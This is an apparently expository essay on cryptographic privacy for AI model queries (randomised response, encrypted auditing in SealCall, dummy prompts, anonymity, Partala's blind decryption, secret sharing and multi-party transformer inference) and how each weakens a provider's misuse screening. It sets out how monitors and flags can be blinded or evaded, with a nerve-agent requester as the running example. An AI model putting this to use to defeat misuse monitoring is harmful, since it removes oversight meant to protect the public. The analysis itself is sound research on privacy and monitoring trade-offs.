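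A provider could add noise to the flag using randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes give the wrong answer on purpose. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) analyses a version that flips a yes-or-no answer with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, this flips 27% of verdicts, so even with a perfect classifier, the provider would flag 27% of harmless prompts.

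A provider learns more about an account as blurred flags accumulate, because the privacy losses of independent releases add up. If an account sends seven prompts and the provider gets a flag blurred at $\varepsilon = 1$ for each, all seven flags fire for about 11% of accounts that send only harmful prompts, but for only 0.01% of accounts that send only harmless ones. The ratio is $e^7$, or about 1,100, so the provider learns a good deal about an account when all seven fire.

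### When misuse is rare

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of the harmful prompts and 0.1% of the rest. In a million prompts, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged prompts are harmful.

The classifier flags roughly one prompt in 918. If the prompt alone determines the verdict, each flag gives the provider $\log_2 918$, or almost 10 bits, of information about the prompt, enough to pick out one topic from about 900 equally likely ones. The absence of a flag gives it less than 0.002 bits. Averaged over all prompts, the leak is

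$$0.00109 \times 9.84 + 0.99891 \times 0.0016 \approx 0.012 \text{ bits}.$$

This is consistent with the earlier limit, under which 0.01 bits allowed a gap of only 12 points, because the coin toss in that case made half the prompts harmful. In ordinary traffic the same flag is rarely raised, so it reveals less information on average.

The average is therefore a poor guide to how much information users give up. Most give up almost nothing, but about 1,000 harmless prompts in every million are flagged. Less than a tenth of the 0.012 bits is about whether the prompt is harmful. Nearly all the rest is about which harmless prompts the classifier flags by mistake, which probably happens more often to a chemist's prompts than to most people's.

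Better classifiers help, but the base rate limits how much. The Anthropic system that flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a shadow run would raise 500 flags per million prompts. If 100 prompts per million were harmful, 400 of those 500 flags would be false even if the system caught every harmful prompt. The true rate of misuse may be higher or lower.

### What encryption can and cannot do about it

No computational assumption removes this limit. Computational security means that no feasible calculation on the provider's view can tell two prompts apart. If the view includes a flag that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, reading the flag is such a calculation, so the view fails to hide the prompt even in this weaker sense.

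Cryptography can, however, limit what the provider learns to the flag, which shows only whether the rule $R$ forbids the prompt. The large $\varepsilon$ would then apply only between an allowed prompt and a forbidden one, and it could be zero between two allowed prompts. Many customers would probably accept that. A protocol can also withhold flags until an account has collected several, though any flag the provider receives is still informative.

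This protection depends on the rule. A provider that can write any rule could forbid prompt 1 for a day, and every flag would then identify somebody asking about caffeine. Users would need a way to check which rule the protocol applies, and that it applies the same one to everybody.

### An auditor that never learns the verdict

The verdict can also go to someone other than the company doing the screening. In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a system, SealCall, for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. In their example, an office agent is allowed to read internal price lists but may send a customer only the public quotation. An outside auditor could check each message before it goes out, but an ordinary auditor would have to read the internal prices to do so.

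In SealCall, a controller that the user trusts handles the readable text:

1. It collects the user's task, the action the agent proposes and the relevant history, and converts them into a list of numbers (256 of them in the configuration used for timing).
2. It encrypts the list with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read, and sends it to the auditor.
3. The auditor compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns the similarity scores, still encrypted.
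4. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the action if the highest one exceeds a threshold.

The auditor sees ciphertexts, their layout and the timing of requests. It never has the decryption key, so it doesn't learn the prompt or the verdict. The protection is computational and assumes an honest-but-curious auditor. A malicious auditor could return a false score.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 recorded actions, 535 of them unsafe. It wrongly blocked 11.2% of safe actions and had an F1 score of 0.840. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of blocked actions that were unsafe, and a perfect system scores 1. A plain logistic regression on the same inputs did better, with an F1 score of 0.913 and 8.9% of safe actions wrongly blocked. Encryption did not cause the errors, since encrypted and unencrypted scoring gave the same decision in all 760 comparisons.

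A harder test kept the proposed action the same and changed only what the user had authorised. Each of its 80 scenarios had a safe and an unsafe version, with two wordings of both. Neither SealCall nor any of the alternatives got all four decisions right in any scenario.

Encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds, while scoring the same numbers unencrypted on the user's side took about 19 microseconds. In return for the delay, the user benefits from examples that a specialist company maintains. Those examples are not secret from the user, though, because a controller that sends suitable test inputs can reconstruct them from the scores.

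SealCall can protect a user from her own agent's mistakes, as Luo and colleagues designed it to do. It would do little to stop a user who wants to make a nerve agent. She controls the controller, so she can ignore its verdict, and she can study the examples to see what the auditor looks for. If her agent runs on a provider's ordinary API, the provider still reads everything she sends to the model.

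### Hiding a prompt among dummies

It takes much less computation to let the provider read the prompt but leave it unsure which of several prompts is the real one. *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with a small language model on the user's own computer. The software splits the prompt in two, and the small model writes several alternative endings. The software then adds random noise to the numbers that represent the words, shuffles the versions and sends them all. The provider answers every version, and the user keeps the answer to the real prompt.

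In one example, a user asks about the highest salary for an embedded developer in the car industry with seven years' experience. The dummy questions are about an embedded systems architect in Germany, an engineer in Bangalore and so on. The provider doesn't know which question is real, but it can tell that somebody wants to know about salaries in embedded computing.

Even perfect dummy prompts would hide very little in the sense used here. With nine of them, the provider knows the real prompt is one of ten, so it needs only about 3.3 more bits ($\log_2 10$) to identify it. The actual dummies are not perfect, and a model can pick out the real prompt more often than chance. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sets of ten based on real user prompts, it picked the right one 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. With nineteen dummies, it was right 13% of the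 time, compared with 5% by chance.

The noise is also meant to protect the wording. For an ordinary text API, the software has to turn the noisy numbers back into words, and at $\varepsilon = 3$ this changed 18 of 20,199 tokens in one test set and 323 of 262,051 in another. About 99.9% of the tokens therefore reached the provider unchanged. This $\varepsilon$ isn't comparable with the values in the table above, because Liu and colleagues multiply it by the distance in meaning between two prompts. The guarantee is therefore weakest for prompts that differ a lot, as a harmful and a harmless one often would.

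Stronger noise makes the answers worse. With nine dummies and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, a model's accuracy at judging film reviews fell from 82% to about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding dummies recovers much of the loss but takes more computing time. A 1,024-token prompt took 175 milliseconds alone and 1,003 with 24 dummies, even when all the versions shared their first 80% and the server processed that part only once.

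Because so much of the text remains, the provider can run its usual classifier on every version and refuse the forbidden ones, but a flag would be weaker evidence of misuse. If each harmless version has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, independently of the others, a set of ten has a chance of about 1%. If one user in 10,000 sends a harmful prompt, the share of flags that reflect a real harmful prompt falls from about 8% for single prompts to about 1% for sets of ten. A user whose set contained a request for a nerve agent could also say that her software made it up.

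### Hiding who asked

Anonymity services remove the sender's name but leave the prompt readable, so the provider knows that somebody asked about a particular compound but not who. Query privacy hides what the prompt was about, though the provider may still know that the chemist sent one.

Some of these services are proxies, which pass on prompts from many customers without their names or network addresses. Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead use partially blind signatures. The provider signs a token without seeing its serial number, so it can later check that the token is valid without knowing which customer received it. *SharedRequest* (2026) combines anonymity with dummy requests. An intermediary pools requests from many users, adds invented ones and passes the shuffled mixture to the provider. The intermediary can't read the users' private details, but the provider decrypts them to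 answer.

The text of a conversation can reveal who wrote it. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 175,000 real conversations. They treated the latest quarter of each dataset as anonymous and the earlier conversations as a history the provider could link to named users. They then matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar earlier one.

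Among programmers using coding agents, this method correctly identified 50–75% of users in at least one conversation, compared with up to about 10% of general chatbot users. In both cases, the threshold also falsely matched 10% of users who had no history with the provider. The programmers' figure is rough because it comes from only about 30 people, but it is plausible because programmers tend to return to the same projects. Software that rewrote prompts to disguise their style made almost no difference.

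Anonymity affects screening in roughly the opposite way from query privacy. The provider can run its best classifier on the full prompt and answer and withhold anything dangerous. But when it flags a request, it has no account to warn or ban, and the same person can return with a reworded request that the provider can't link to the first. Blocking the proxy would stop that person, but it would also block all the proxy's other customers.

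## Perfectly secret blind decryption and what it would let a provider screen

In blind decryption, a key holder helps a user decrypt one ciphertext without learning the resulting message. The chemist might use this to buy one answer privately. The provider could send her all the permitted answers encrypted, then help her decrypt one of them. *Symmetric Blind Decryption with Perfect Secrecy* (Partala, 2015) describes a version with information-theoretic security for everyone involved, which the oblivious transfer theorem seems at first to rule out.

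### From electronic money to encrypted files

The idea began with payments. A bank that knows the serial number of every digital coin it issues can recognise the coins when shops pay them in, and so trace each customer's purchases. David Chaum's *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983) proposed that the bank sign coins without seeing their serial numbers, as the provider does with anonymous tokens in Mao and colleagues' scheme.

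The same trick works for decryption. In RSA, a common form of public-key encryption, the sender raises a message to a public power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number $N$. Take $N = 33$, with public power 3 and secret power 7. The message 5 becomes $5^3 = 125$, which leaves the remainder 26. A user who holds 26 can have it decrypted blindly:

1. She picks a random number, say 4, and multiplies her ciphertext by $4^3$. The result, $26 \times 64$, leaves the remainder 14, and she sends 14 to the key holder.
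2. The key holder computes $14^7$, which leaves the remainder 20, and sends that back.
3. She divides 20 by 4 and gets 5.

The key holder has seen only the number 14. For every message that shares no factor with 33, exactly one choice of random number would have produced 14, so unlimited computing power would not help the key holder work out the message. The key holder's own secret is less well protected, because anyone who can factor $N$ can calculate the secret power. Real systems rely on an $N$ too large to factor in practice.

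In *Blind Signature System* (1984), Chaum proved the corresponding result for payments, which is that even a bank and a shop working together learn nothing from the protocol about who paid. In *Security Without Identification* (1985), he described a larger system with the same imbalance, in which individuals have unconditional privacy and organisations depend on codes that somebody could in principle break. The theorem allows this because it forbids unconditional protection only for both sides at once.

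Kouichi Sakurai and Yoshinori Yamane formalized blind decryption in the mid-1990s, but most early schemes were insecure against users who sent specially altered ciphertexts. *Secure Blind Decryption* (Green, 2011) presented what Green believed was the first practical scheme to resist such users under a strong definition of security. Users must prove that their requests are well formed without revealing them. Green had in mind companies that keep their files encrypted and make employees ask a central server to decrypt them. An investor could profit from that server's records by learning which files executives were opening before a merger. The scheme adds about 640 bytes to each file, and its security is computational.

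Later papers propose blind decryption for other kinds of stored material. *Blind Decryption for Preserving Privacy in the DRM System* (Prihandoko and Ghodosi, 2021) applies it to digital rights management, the software that controls access to copyrighted works. *Privacy-preserving server-supported decryption* (Laud, Pankova and Vakarjuk, 2024) presents a version for digital identity wallets. The phone and a server each hold half of a key, and the server helps the phone decrypt a credential, such as a driving licence, without learning which one.

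Laud and colleagues also found a gap in Green's definition of security. The definition covers only users who follow the protocol, so a scheme could satisfy it even if the server gave its secret key to anyone who set a special bit that those users never set. Green's own scheme has no such bit.

### Partala's three parties

Partala's scheme has an Encryptor, which chooses the messages and encrypts them, a Decryptor, which holds the decryption key, and a user called Alice, who may open exactly one message. It has to meet three conditions:

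- The Encryptor knows all the messages, but it must not learn which one Alice opened, even if it watches her exchange with the Decryptor.
- Once Alice has opened one message, its ciphertext and a second ciphertext together must tell her nothing about the second message.
- The Decryptor knows the key, Alice's request $c'$ and its own reply $m'$, but these must not change the probability of any message: $P(M = m \mid c', m') = P(M = m)$.

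Ordinary one-time pads would not be enough. If the Encryptor used a separate pad for each numbered message, Alice would have to tell the Decryptor which pad she needed, and the number would identify her message. The Decryptor would also have to store a pad for every message on the list.

Partala instead uses a two-part key $(x, y)$ that generates all the pads. The parties agree on a prime number $p$ of at least 5, and messages are numbers from 0 to $p - 1$. The Encryptor gives each message a random label $z$ between 1 and $p - 1$, never using the same label twice, and computes

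$$q(z) = xz^2 + yz \bmod p, \qquad v = m + q(z) \bmod p, \qquad c = pv + z.$$

Here $q(z)$ is the pad, $v$ is the masked message and $c$ is the ciphertext. Anyone holding $c$ can find the label, which is the remainder when $c$ is divided by $p$. To open a message, Alice sends its label to the Decryptor, which replies with $-q(z) \bmod p$, and she adds this to $v$.

With $p = 7$ and the key $(3, 5)$, two messages might look like this:

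| Message | Label $z$ | Pad $3z^2 + 5z \bmod 7$ | Masked message | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | $7 \times 3 + 1 = 22$ |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | $7 \times 4 + 4 = 32$ |

Alice picks 32 and sends its remainder, 4. The Decryptor works out that the pad for label 4 is 5 and replies with $-5 \bmod 7$, which is 2. Alice adds 2 to the masked message 4 and gets 6.

The Decryptor knows that somebody wanted the pad for label 4, but not which message that pad encrypted. The Encryptor chose the labels at random, so label 4 was as likely to belong to the first message as to the second.

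Alice, for her part, now knows that the pad for label 4 is 5. Seven keys are consistent with that, and each gives a different answer for the other ciphertext:

| Possible key | (0, 3) | (1, 6) | (2, 2) | (3, 5) | (4, 1) | (5, 4) | (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message in ciphertext 22 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

All seven keys are equally likely, so she has learned nothing about the other message. The key needs two parts because if the pad were $yz$, one reply would reveal $y$ and with it every other pad.

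A second reply would also reveal everything. If Alice knew that label 1 has pad 1 and label 4 has pad 5, she could solve two equations for the two unknowns and recover the key $(3, 5)$. Each key can therefore be used for only one decryption, after which the Encryptor has to encrypt the whole list again under a new key.

### The outer layer

So far the Decryptor has not seen the list of ciphertexts. If it had seen 22 and 32, it would have known that Alice chose 32, because only 32 leaves the remainder 4. It could also have used the key to read both messages. The Encryptor assigned the labels, so it too could recognise her choice, from the request alone.

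Partala therefore encrypts everything a second time with a perfectly secret cipher, such as the one-time pad. Alice and the Encryptor share one set of keys, which hides the list from the Decryptor. Alice and the Decryptor share another pair of keys, which hides her request and the reply from the Encryptor.

Partala remarked that no earlier blind decryption scheme seemed to give users information-theoretic privacy. Chaum's RSA trick arguably did, as the example with 33 suggests. Partala's scheme adds information-theoretic protection of the list from Alice, at least when the list contains two messages.

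### Why the theorem still holds

The theorem concerns two parties who share no secrets, but Partala adds a third party, and all three share keys in advance. If the Encryptor and the Decryptor were one organisation, it would know which message had label 4 and would see Alice ask for label 4. Partala says this case is oblivious transfer, for which information-theoretic security is impossible.

If one provider acted as both Encryptor and Decryptor, the shared keys would not protect Alice's privacy, because the provider would know all of them. Shared secrets can make two-party oblivious transfer possible when a dealer gives Alice a pad and the provider doesn't know which one she has, but this scheme has no dealer. Alice's privacy depends on the Encryptor and the Decryptor not pooling what they know. The Encryptor also depends on the Decryptor not to give Alice the key.

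If the Encryptor keeps its list of labels and the Decryptor keeps a record of requests, they could identify Alice's choice years later with a single email containing the number 4. *Quantum secure blind decryption with two users* (Hayashi and Ito, 2026) studies this danger in a related setting, where one user holds a ciphertext, the servers hold a numbered collection of one-time keys, and a second user is to receive the message. It proves that one server cannot keep its keys secret without learning either the message or the number of the key. Two servers that don't communicate with each other can, but unless the protocol uses quantum communication, they can always reconstruct the message by comparing records afterwards.

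Hayashi and Ito's quantum version keeps the message secret even then, as long as the servers did not communicate during the protocol and the user received the right result. However, it does not hide the key's number. That matters less when the servers have never had access to the message, as in Hayashi and Ito's example of a family's will. But a provider that wrote every answer on a list could use the number alone to identify which one Alice had read.

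Partala's proofs also cover only passive opponents, which the 2017 journal version calls honest-but-curious. If the Decryptor replies 3 instead of 2, Alice adds 3 to 4 and gets 0 instead of 6, and she can't tell that anything went wrong. An Encryptor could corrupt a single entry and see whether she complains, which would reveal that she had chosen it. Green discusses a similar attack, in which the key holder creates malformed ciphertexts, and notes that his scheme needs an additional proof to prevent it.

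### Three messages are too many for one key

Partala's second condition, which protects the remaining messages from Alice, has a weakness that matters for any realistic list. The aim is that she learn nothing about the others, but the formal condition considers only one of them at a time. Add a third message, 0, with label 2. Its pad is $3 \times 4 + 5 \times 2 = 22$, which leaves the remainder 1, so its ciphertext is $7 \times 1 + 2 = 9$. Alice now holds 22, 32 and 9, with masked messages 3, 4 and 1. The three pads add up to

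$$x(1 + 16 + 4) + y(1 + 4 + 2) = 21x + 7y,$$

which is a multiple of 7 whatever the key is. The masked messages therefore have the same total as the real ones, apart from multiples of 7. Alice can add up 3, 4 and 1 and conclude that the three messages sum to 1 modulo 7, before the Decryptor has helped her with anything.

With real text, this weakness can expose the whole list. Suppose each answer is 17,000 bits long, so the two-part key has 34,000 bits, and only one in $2^{12{,}000}$ strings of an answer's length is sensible English. A user with unlimited computing power can try every key on three ciphertexts. The expected number of wrong keys that turn all three into sensible English is about $2^{34{,}000 - 36{,}000}$, which is practically zero, so she can find the right key without paying for any answers.

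A user with an ordinary laptop could do nearly as well if she already knew one answer word for word. After buying a second answer, she would have two messages with their ciphertexts and could solve for the key as before. A provider that filled its forbidden entries with a standard refusal would give every customer the known text she needs.

Separate random pads solve this problem. The Encryptor and the Decryptor share one pad for each message, and the Encryptor assigns the pads in a random order that it reveals only to Alice. If she asks for the pad in position 712, the Decryptor cannot tell which message it encrypts. Opening one message reveals nothing to her about the others, however many there are and whatever she already knows. The Decryptor has to store pads as long, in total, as the text on the list, which Partala wanted to avoid. But a short key cannot perfectly hide a long list, for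 the same reason that a one-time pad has to be as long as its message.

### A menu of answers from an AI model

Partala's paper covers stored files and payments, not AI, so applying it to a language model is an analogy. The model's developer would be the Encryptor. It would run the model on a list of prompts in advance, remove anything its rule forbids, and send the chemist a menu of encrypted answers. A separate organisation would be the Decryptor and run a key server, which would release what the chemist needs to open one answer per request. The key server would not need the model or any of its answers.

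In the four-prompt example, the menu lists aspirin, caffeine and ibuprofen. The chemist opens the caffeine answer, and neither the developer nor the key server learns which of the three she read. If she had looked for the nerve agent, she wouldn't have found it, and neither of them would know she had looked. Like the table of permitted answers, the menu is a blind gate, but it also lets the developer sell answers one at a time, provided that every answer has its own pad and the key server doesn't help customers cheat.

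The developer does all the screening before the customer arrives, which has some advantages over an ordinary API, where a classifier has to decide within moments. The developer can examine each prompt together with its answer, which is how Cunningham and colleagues caught the "food flavorings" trick. It can also have its own chemist read the doubtful ones. At five minutes each, reading a million entries would take one person about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. The developer can also send different menus to different people, such as a longer one to a licensed toxicologist.

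The key server can identify each customer and count their requests, so it can charge for each answer, enforce a daily limit or turn away a customer who has not paid. Recent computational schemes provide the same control. *PRETTINESS* (2026), a system for storing people's personal attributes, uses Laud and colleagues' protocol and requires that a cheating client never decrypt more ciphertexts than the server approved. A server that charges must set the same price for every answer, since a price that varied with the customer's choice would reveal something about it.

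Nobody can flag a choice while the two organisations keep their information separate. The developer could, however, add a decoy entry about nerve agents and tell the key server its label, so that the server could flag anyone who asked for it. This would break strict query privacy, and a customer could not check that the developer had shared only the decoy's label and not also the one for caffeine.

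### The cost of each question

Suppose the menu has a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so an answer takes 17,000. Partala's ciphertexts are twice as long as the messages, which makes 34,000 bits per answer and 4.25 gigabytes for the menu. The outer layer needs an equally long key. Because one decryption uses up the two-part key, the developer has to supply all of this again for the next question. With a separate pad for each answer, the key server has to store far more, but opening one answer leaves the others sealed, so the same menu and pads also serve for later questions:

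| | Partala's two-part key (for every question) | A separate pad for each answer (once) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted menu | 4.25 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Outer key shared by developer and user | 4.25 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Key material at the key server | 8.5 KB | 2.1 GB |

With separate pads, each question also uses about 2.1 KB of fresh key to hide the request and the reply from the developer.

Even with the two-part key, the download is tolerable for an occasional question, since 4.25 gigabytes takes a little under six minutes over a 100-megabit connection. The outer key is harder to supply. The developer can't send it over the internet with unconditional security unless it and the chemist already share another key of the same length, so it would have to deliver the key by hand on a drive. But then it might as well put the encrypted menus on the drive instead, because private delivery makes the outer layer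 around them unnecessary. A one-terabyte drive would hold about 235 of Partala's menus, enough for 235 questions, whereas a single menu with separate pads would last until the chemist had opened every answer on it.

By comparison, the developer could send the same million answers as a readable table, which takes 2.1 gigabytes once and gives the chemist perfect query privacy for as many questions as she likes. Blind decryption requires more resources, and its only advantage over the table is that it keeps secret the answers she has not paid for. Partala suggests replacing the truly random keys with pseudorandom ones, which a computer generates from a short secret. The developer would then have much less key material to deliver, but the security would be computational.

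No amount of storage could hold an entry for every open-ended prompt. A million entries are a negligible share of the $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and each follow-up question would need its own entry. The chemist's most sensitive prompts are also the ones a developer is least likely to have put on a menu, because they probably concern compounds that nobody outside her company has thought of.

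The services that could work this way are more like reference works than chatbots. They might offer standard laboratory procedures, information about drug interactions, or advice on medical conditions that people are embarrassed to ask about. With separate pads, a catalogue of 10,000 such answers would need about 21 megabytes of ciphertext, which a customer would download only once. The model would write the entries and perhaps help check them, but it would not be involved when a customer asked a question.

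## Dividing the provider into organisations that do not share what they see

Partala's scheme separates the developer from the key server, but it can deliver only answers the developer has written in advance. If the chemist asks something new, somebody has to compute an answer from her prompt. Two or more organisations can do this together without any of them seeing the prompt, as long as they do not pool what they receive, an assumption cryptographers call non-collusion.

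### Splitting the prompt

Suppose every prompt has a code from 0 to 6, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 7. To ask about code $x$, the chemist picks a random number $a$ from 0 to 6 and computes $b = x - a$. She sends $a$ to one organisation's server and $b$ to another organisation's server. For code 5, she might send 2 and 3.

Whatever she wanted to ask, the first server had a 1/7 chance of receiving a 2, and the second had a 1/7 chance of receiving a 3. In effect, one server holds a one-time pad and the other holds the message encrypted with it. Neither server can work out the code alone, however much computing power it has, but together they can recover it by adding 2 and 3. This technique is called secret sharing, and the two numbers are called shares.

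### A blind gate on two servers

*Protecting Data Privacy in Private Information Retrieval Schemes* (Gertner, Ishai and colleagues, 1999) introduced a protocol called conditional disclosure of secrets. Several parties each hold part of an input. An outsider who knows the whole input learns a secret from them only if the input meets some condition, and the parties need not learn whether it does.

Let $t$ be the code of a permitted prompt and $s$ its answer, also written as a number from 0 to 6. Both servers know $t$ and $s$, along with two random numbers, $r$ and $w$, that the chemist does not know. The first server sends her $s + r(a - t) + w$ and the second sends $rb - w$. She adds the replies:

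$$s + r(a - t) + w + rb - w = s + r(x - t).$$

If $x = t$, the last term is zero and she has the answer. Otherwise, $r(x - t)$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 6, so it hides $s$ as a one-time pad would. The number $w$ cancels out of the sum, but it is needed because without it she could divide the second reply by $b$ to find $r$.

Take $t = 5$, $s = 4$, $r = 3$, $w = 6$ and $a = 2$:

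| | Code 5 ($b = 3$) | Code 6 ($b = 4$) |
|---|---|---|
| First server's reply | $4 + 3(2 - 5) + 6 = 1$ | $4 + 3(2 - 5) + 6 = 1$ |
| Second server's reply | $3 \times 3 - 6 = 3$ | $3 \times 4 - 6 = 6$ |
| Sum | 4 | 0 |

With code 5, she gets the right answer, 4. With code 6, she gets 0 and learns nothing about the answer, because each possible answer would have produced 0 for exactly one value of $r$. Neither server knows which result she got. This blind gate works even if everyone involved has unlimited computing power.

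The chemist can't get around it by sending badly formed shares, since any two numbers she sends add up to some code. But the servers need a fresh $r$ and $w$ for every request. If they reused them, she could ask for codes 6 and 4 and get $s + r = 0$ and $s - r = 1$. Adding these gives $2s = 1$, so $s = 4$ modulo 7.

The servers can offer a list of answers by repeating the calculation for every permitted code, with new random numbers each time. The chemist can read only the entry that matches her code, so this is unconditional one-out-of-$n$ oblivious transfer with the forbidden entries left out. The second server's reply contains neither $s$ nor $t$, so that server needs only the random numbers, and the developer doesn't have to give it the answers.

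The traffic in this simple version grows in proportion to the length of the list. In a more elaborate scheme by Gertner and colleagues, both servers hold the whole list and traffic grows only with the cube root of its length, so a list a thousand times longer needs about ten times the traffic. They also proved that servers cannot offer this kind of protection if they neither communicate with each other nor share random numbers.

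The condition can be any formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs on the bits of the shares, not just a match with a single code. For each bit of the secret, the servers send at most one bit more than the number of inputs in the formula. With a million inputs and a 17,000-bit answer as the secret, that comes to about 2.1 gigabytes. A neural network that classifies prompts would probably need a far longer formula. The servers also have to know the answer before they can release it, so this protocol does not run a model on a new prompt.

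### Any function, if most of the participants are honest

Running a model requires a more general method. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) proved that $n$ participants can compute any function of their private inputs with unconditional security, as long as fewer than half of them are curious. If the curious participants may also cheat, they must make up fewer than a third. Three participants can therefore tolerate one who is curious, and four can tolerate one who cheats.

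The protocol shares a secret number by making it the value of a line at $z = 0$. To share 5 among three servers, the chemist picks a random slope, say 4, and gives the servers the values of $5 + 4z$ at $z = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 2, 6 and 3 modulo 7. A single server's value is consistent with every possible secret, but any two servers can combine their values to find the line and recover the 5.

The servers can compute on shares without reconstructing the secrets. Suppose a second secret, 3, is the start of the line $3 + 2z$, with shares 5, 0 and 2. If each server adds its own two shares, they get 0, 6 and 5, which lie on a line that starts at $5 + 3 = 8$, or 1 modulo 7. If each server multiplies its two shares, they get 3, 0 and 6, which lie on a parabola that starts at $5 \times 3 = 15$, also 1 modulo 7.

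Three points determine a parabola, so three servers still hold the product between them. Another multiplication would produce a curve that needs more points than they have, so after each multiplication the servers exchange random shares that turn the parabola back into a line with the same starting value. The method needs an honest majority because hiding a secret from $t$ curious servers takes a polynomial of degree $t$, a product of two such polynomials has degree $2t$, and reconstructing it takes $2t + 1$ servers.

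Additions and multiplications are enough to build any finite computation, including a language model with a gate. The participants compute shares of $M(x)$ if the rule allows $x$, or shares of a refusal if it does not, and send them all to the chemist. They can also compute a flag and send its shares to one named party, such as the developer's safety team or an outside body. That party learns only the flag, and nobody else learns it.

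The three participants can be the developer, the second organisation and the chemist's own computer. The developer enters its weights as a private input, the chemist enters her prompt, and the second organisation helps with the arithmetic. The method fails without a third participant because two parties cannot compute even the OR of two private bits without one of them leaking information.

Sharing the work also makes it harder for a developer to add a rule just to find out who asks about caffeine, because the other participants would have to run the rule and would notice it if they could read it. If the developer entered its classifier as another secret input, they could not read the rule and would not notice it.

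### What it costs to run a language model this way

A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, so running one this way requires many exchanges. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that run such models privately. Among systems that protect the whole computation and use the whole model for each token, the largest model had 13 billion weights. That record dates from 2024, and public models have since passed a trillion weights.

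These are the costs of three multi-server systems, with projections by Das and colleagues for a model of 70 billion weights:

| System | Who takes part | Weights | Time per token | Traffic per token | One-time keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | Three servers | 7 billion | 164 s | 2.1 GB | – |
| SIGMA (2024) | Two servers and a dealer | 7–13 billion | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | 255–419 GB |
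| FuseFSS (2026) | Two servers and a dealer | 8 billion | 10.6 s | Not reported | 160 GB |
| PUMA, projected | Three servers | 70 billion | 27 min | 21 GB | – |
| SIGMA, projected | Two servers and a dealer | 70 billion | 115 s | 58 GB | 1.4 TB |

An ordinary server running a model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token. PUMA's figure of 164 seconds excludes the time taken to read the prompt, and *From Models to Services* (2026) gives PUMA's time as about five minutes per token.

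The FuseFSS figures come from *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) and cover one pass through the model with a 64-token input. On the same machines, SIGMA took 12.5 seconds and used 175 gigabytes of keys, so much of the difference between the table's two rows probably comes from newer hardware and a shorter input. At 10.6 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take about an hour and a half and use 80 terabytes of keys, though reusing earlier results could reduce both.

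The computation slows down when the parties' servers are far apart. Ma and colleagues ran BERT-base, a much smaller language model, with each party on its own graphics processor. It took 1.1 seconds, and they estimated that it would take 9.9 seconds over a long-distance link. Truly separate organisations would probably have their servers in different buildings, or even different countries.

The keys are so large because of how SIGMA and FuseFSS handle steps that are awkward to do with shares, such as testing whether a number is negative. Before the prompt arrives, a dealer chooses a random mask for each number that will appear in the calculation. The servers reveal the number plus its mask to each other, and the dealer's keys let them convert this sum into shares of the next result. They can use each mask only once, because reusing one would reveal the difference between the two numbers it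 masked. The dealer knows all the masks, so it could read the whole computation by colluding with either server.

### Which steps are only computationally secure

Adding a truly random mask hides a number unconditionally, but FuseFSS's security proof is computational because the dealer's keys are compressed. A server with unlimited computing power could in principle recover the masks from its own keys. FuseFSS also assumes both servers are honest-but-curious, as do 55 of the 62 systems Das and colleagues reviewed.

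Two-server gates often make a milder compromise. The servers can generate $r$ and $w$ from a short shared seed, much as Partala suggests for keys. Gertner and colleagues note that the other answers are then computationally secret, while the user's privacy remains unconditional because her shares don't depend on the seed.

Ben-Or and colleagues also assume that every pair of participants has a perfectly private line. On the internet, only ordinary encryption protects those lines, so someone who recorded both of the chemist's messages and broke the encryption years later could add the shares and read her prompt. She could avoid this by agreeing a one-time pad with each server in advance, since a share of a 1,000-token prompt takes only about 2 kilobytes. The servers would find this much harder because they exchange gigabytes per token.

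### Screening inside the computation

Ma and colleagues warn that more efficient private inference "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention" that depends on seeing users' queries. They suggest that operators check who is using the service, limit request rates, and audit outputs at authorised points where the system deliberately reveals them.

The first two measures work without the prompt, but they don't distinguish a chemist from a poisoner with a valid account. Auditing outputs does catch misuse, but the user loses her privacy from the auditor, who can guess the question from an answer about purifying caffeine, for example. This could suit a hospital that wants to hide prompts from its AI provider and audit its own staff, though not a member of the public who wants to hide them from everybody.

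The servers could instead run the classifier on shares, as Ben-Or and colleagues' theorem allows. The linear probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system suits this well. If the probe's own weights are public, each server can take the weighted sum of its shares without sending any messages, leaving little more than one comparison per token for the servers to compute together. The second check would take more computation than it does today, because the servers would have to run it on every exchange. An ordinary API runs it only on suspicious exchanges, but here the servers must not learn which ones are suspicious.

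The length of an answer can also reveal the verdict. Das and colleagues point out that a system that encrypts everything may still reveal how many tokens it has processed. If the gate stopped a dangerous answer halfway, the computation would end early on the servers, which would in effect flag the answer to whoever runs them. To hide the verdict, the servers would have to continue to a fixed length, generating tokens that nobody will read.

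### Other routes to unconditional oblivious transfer

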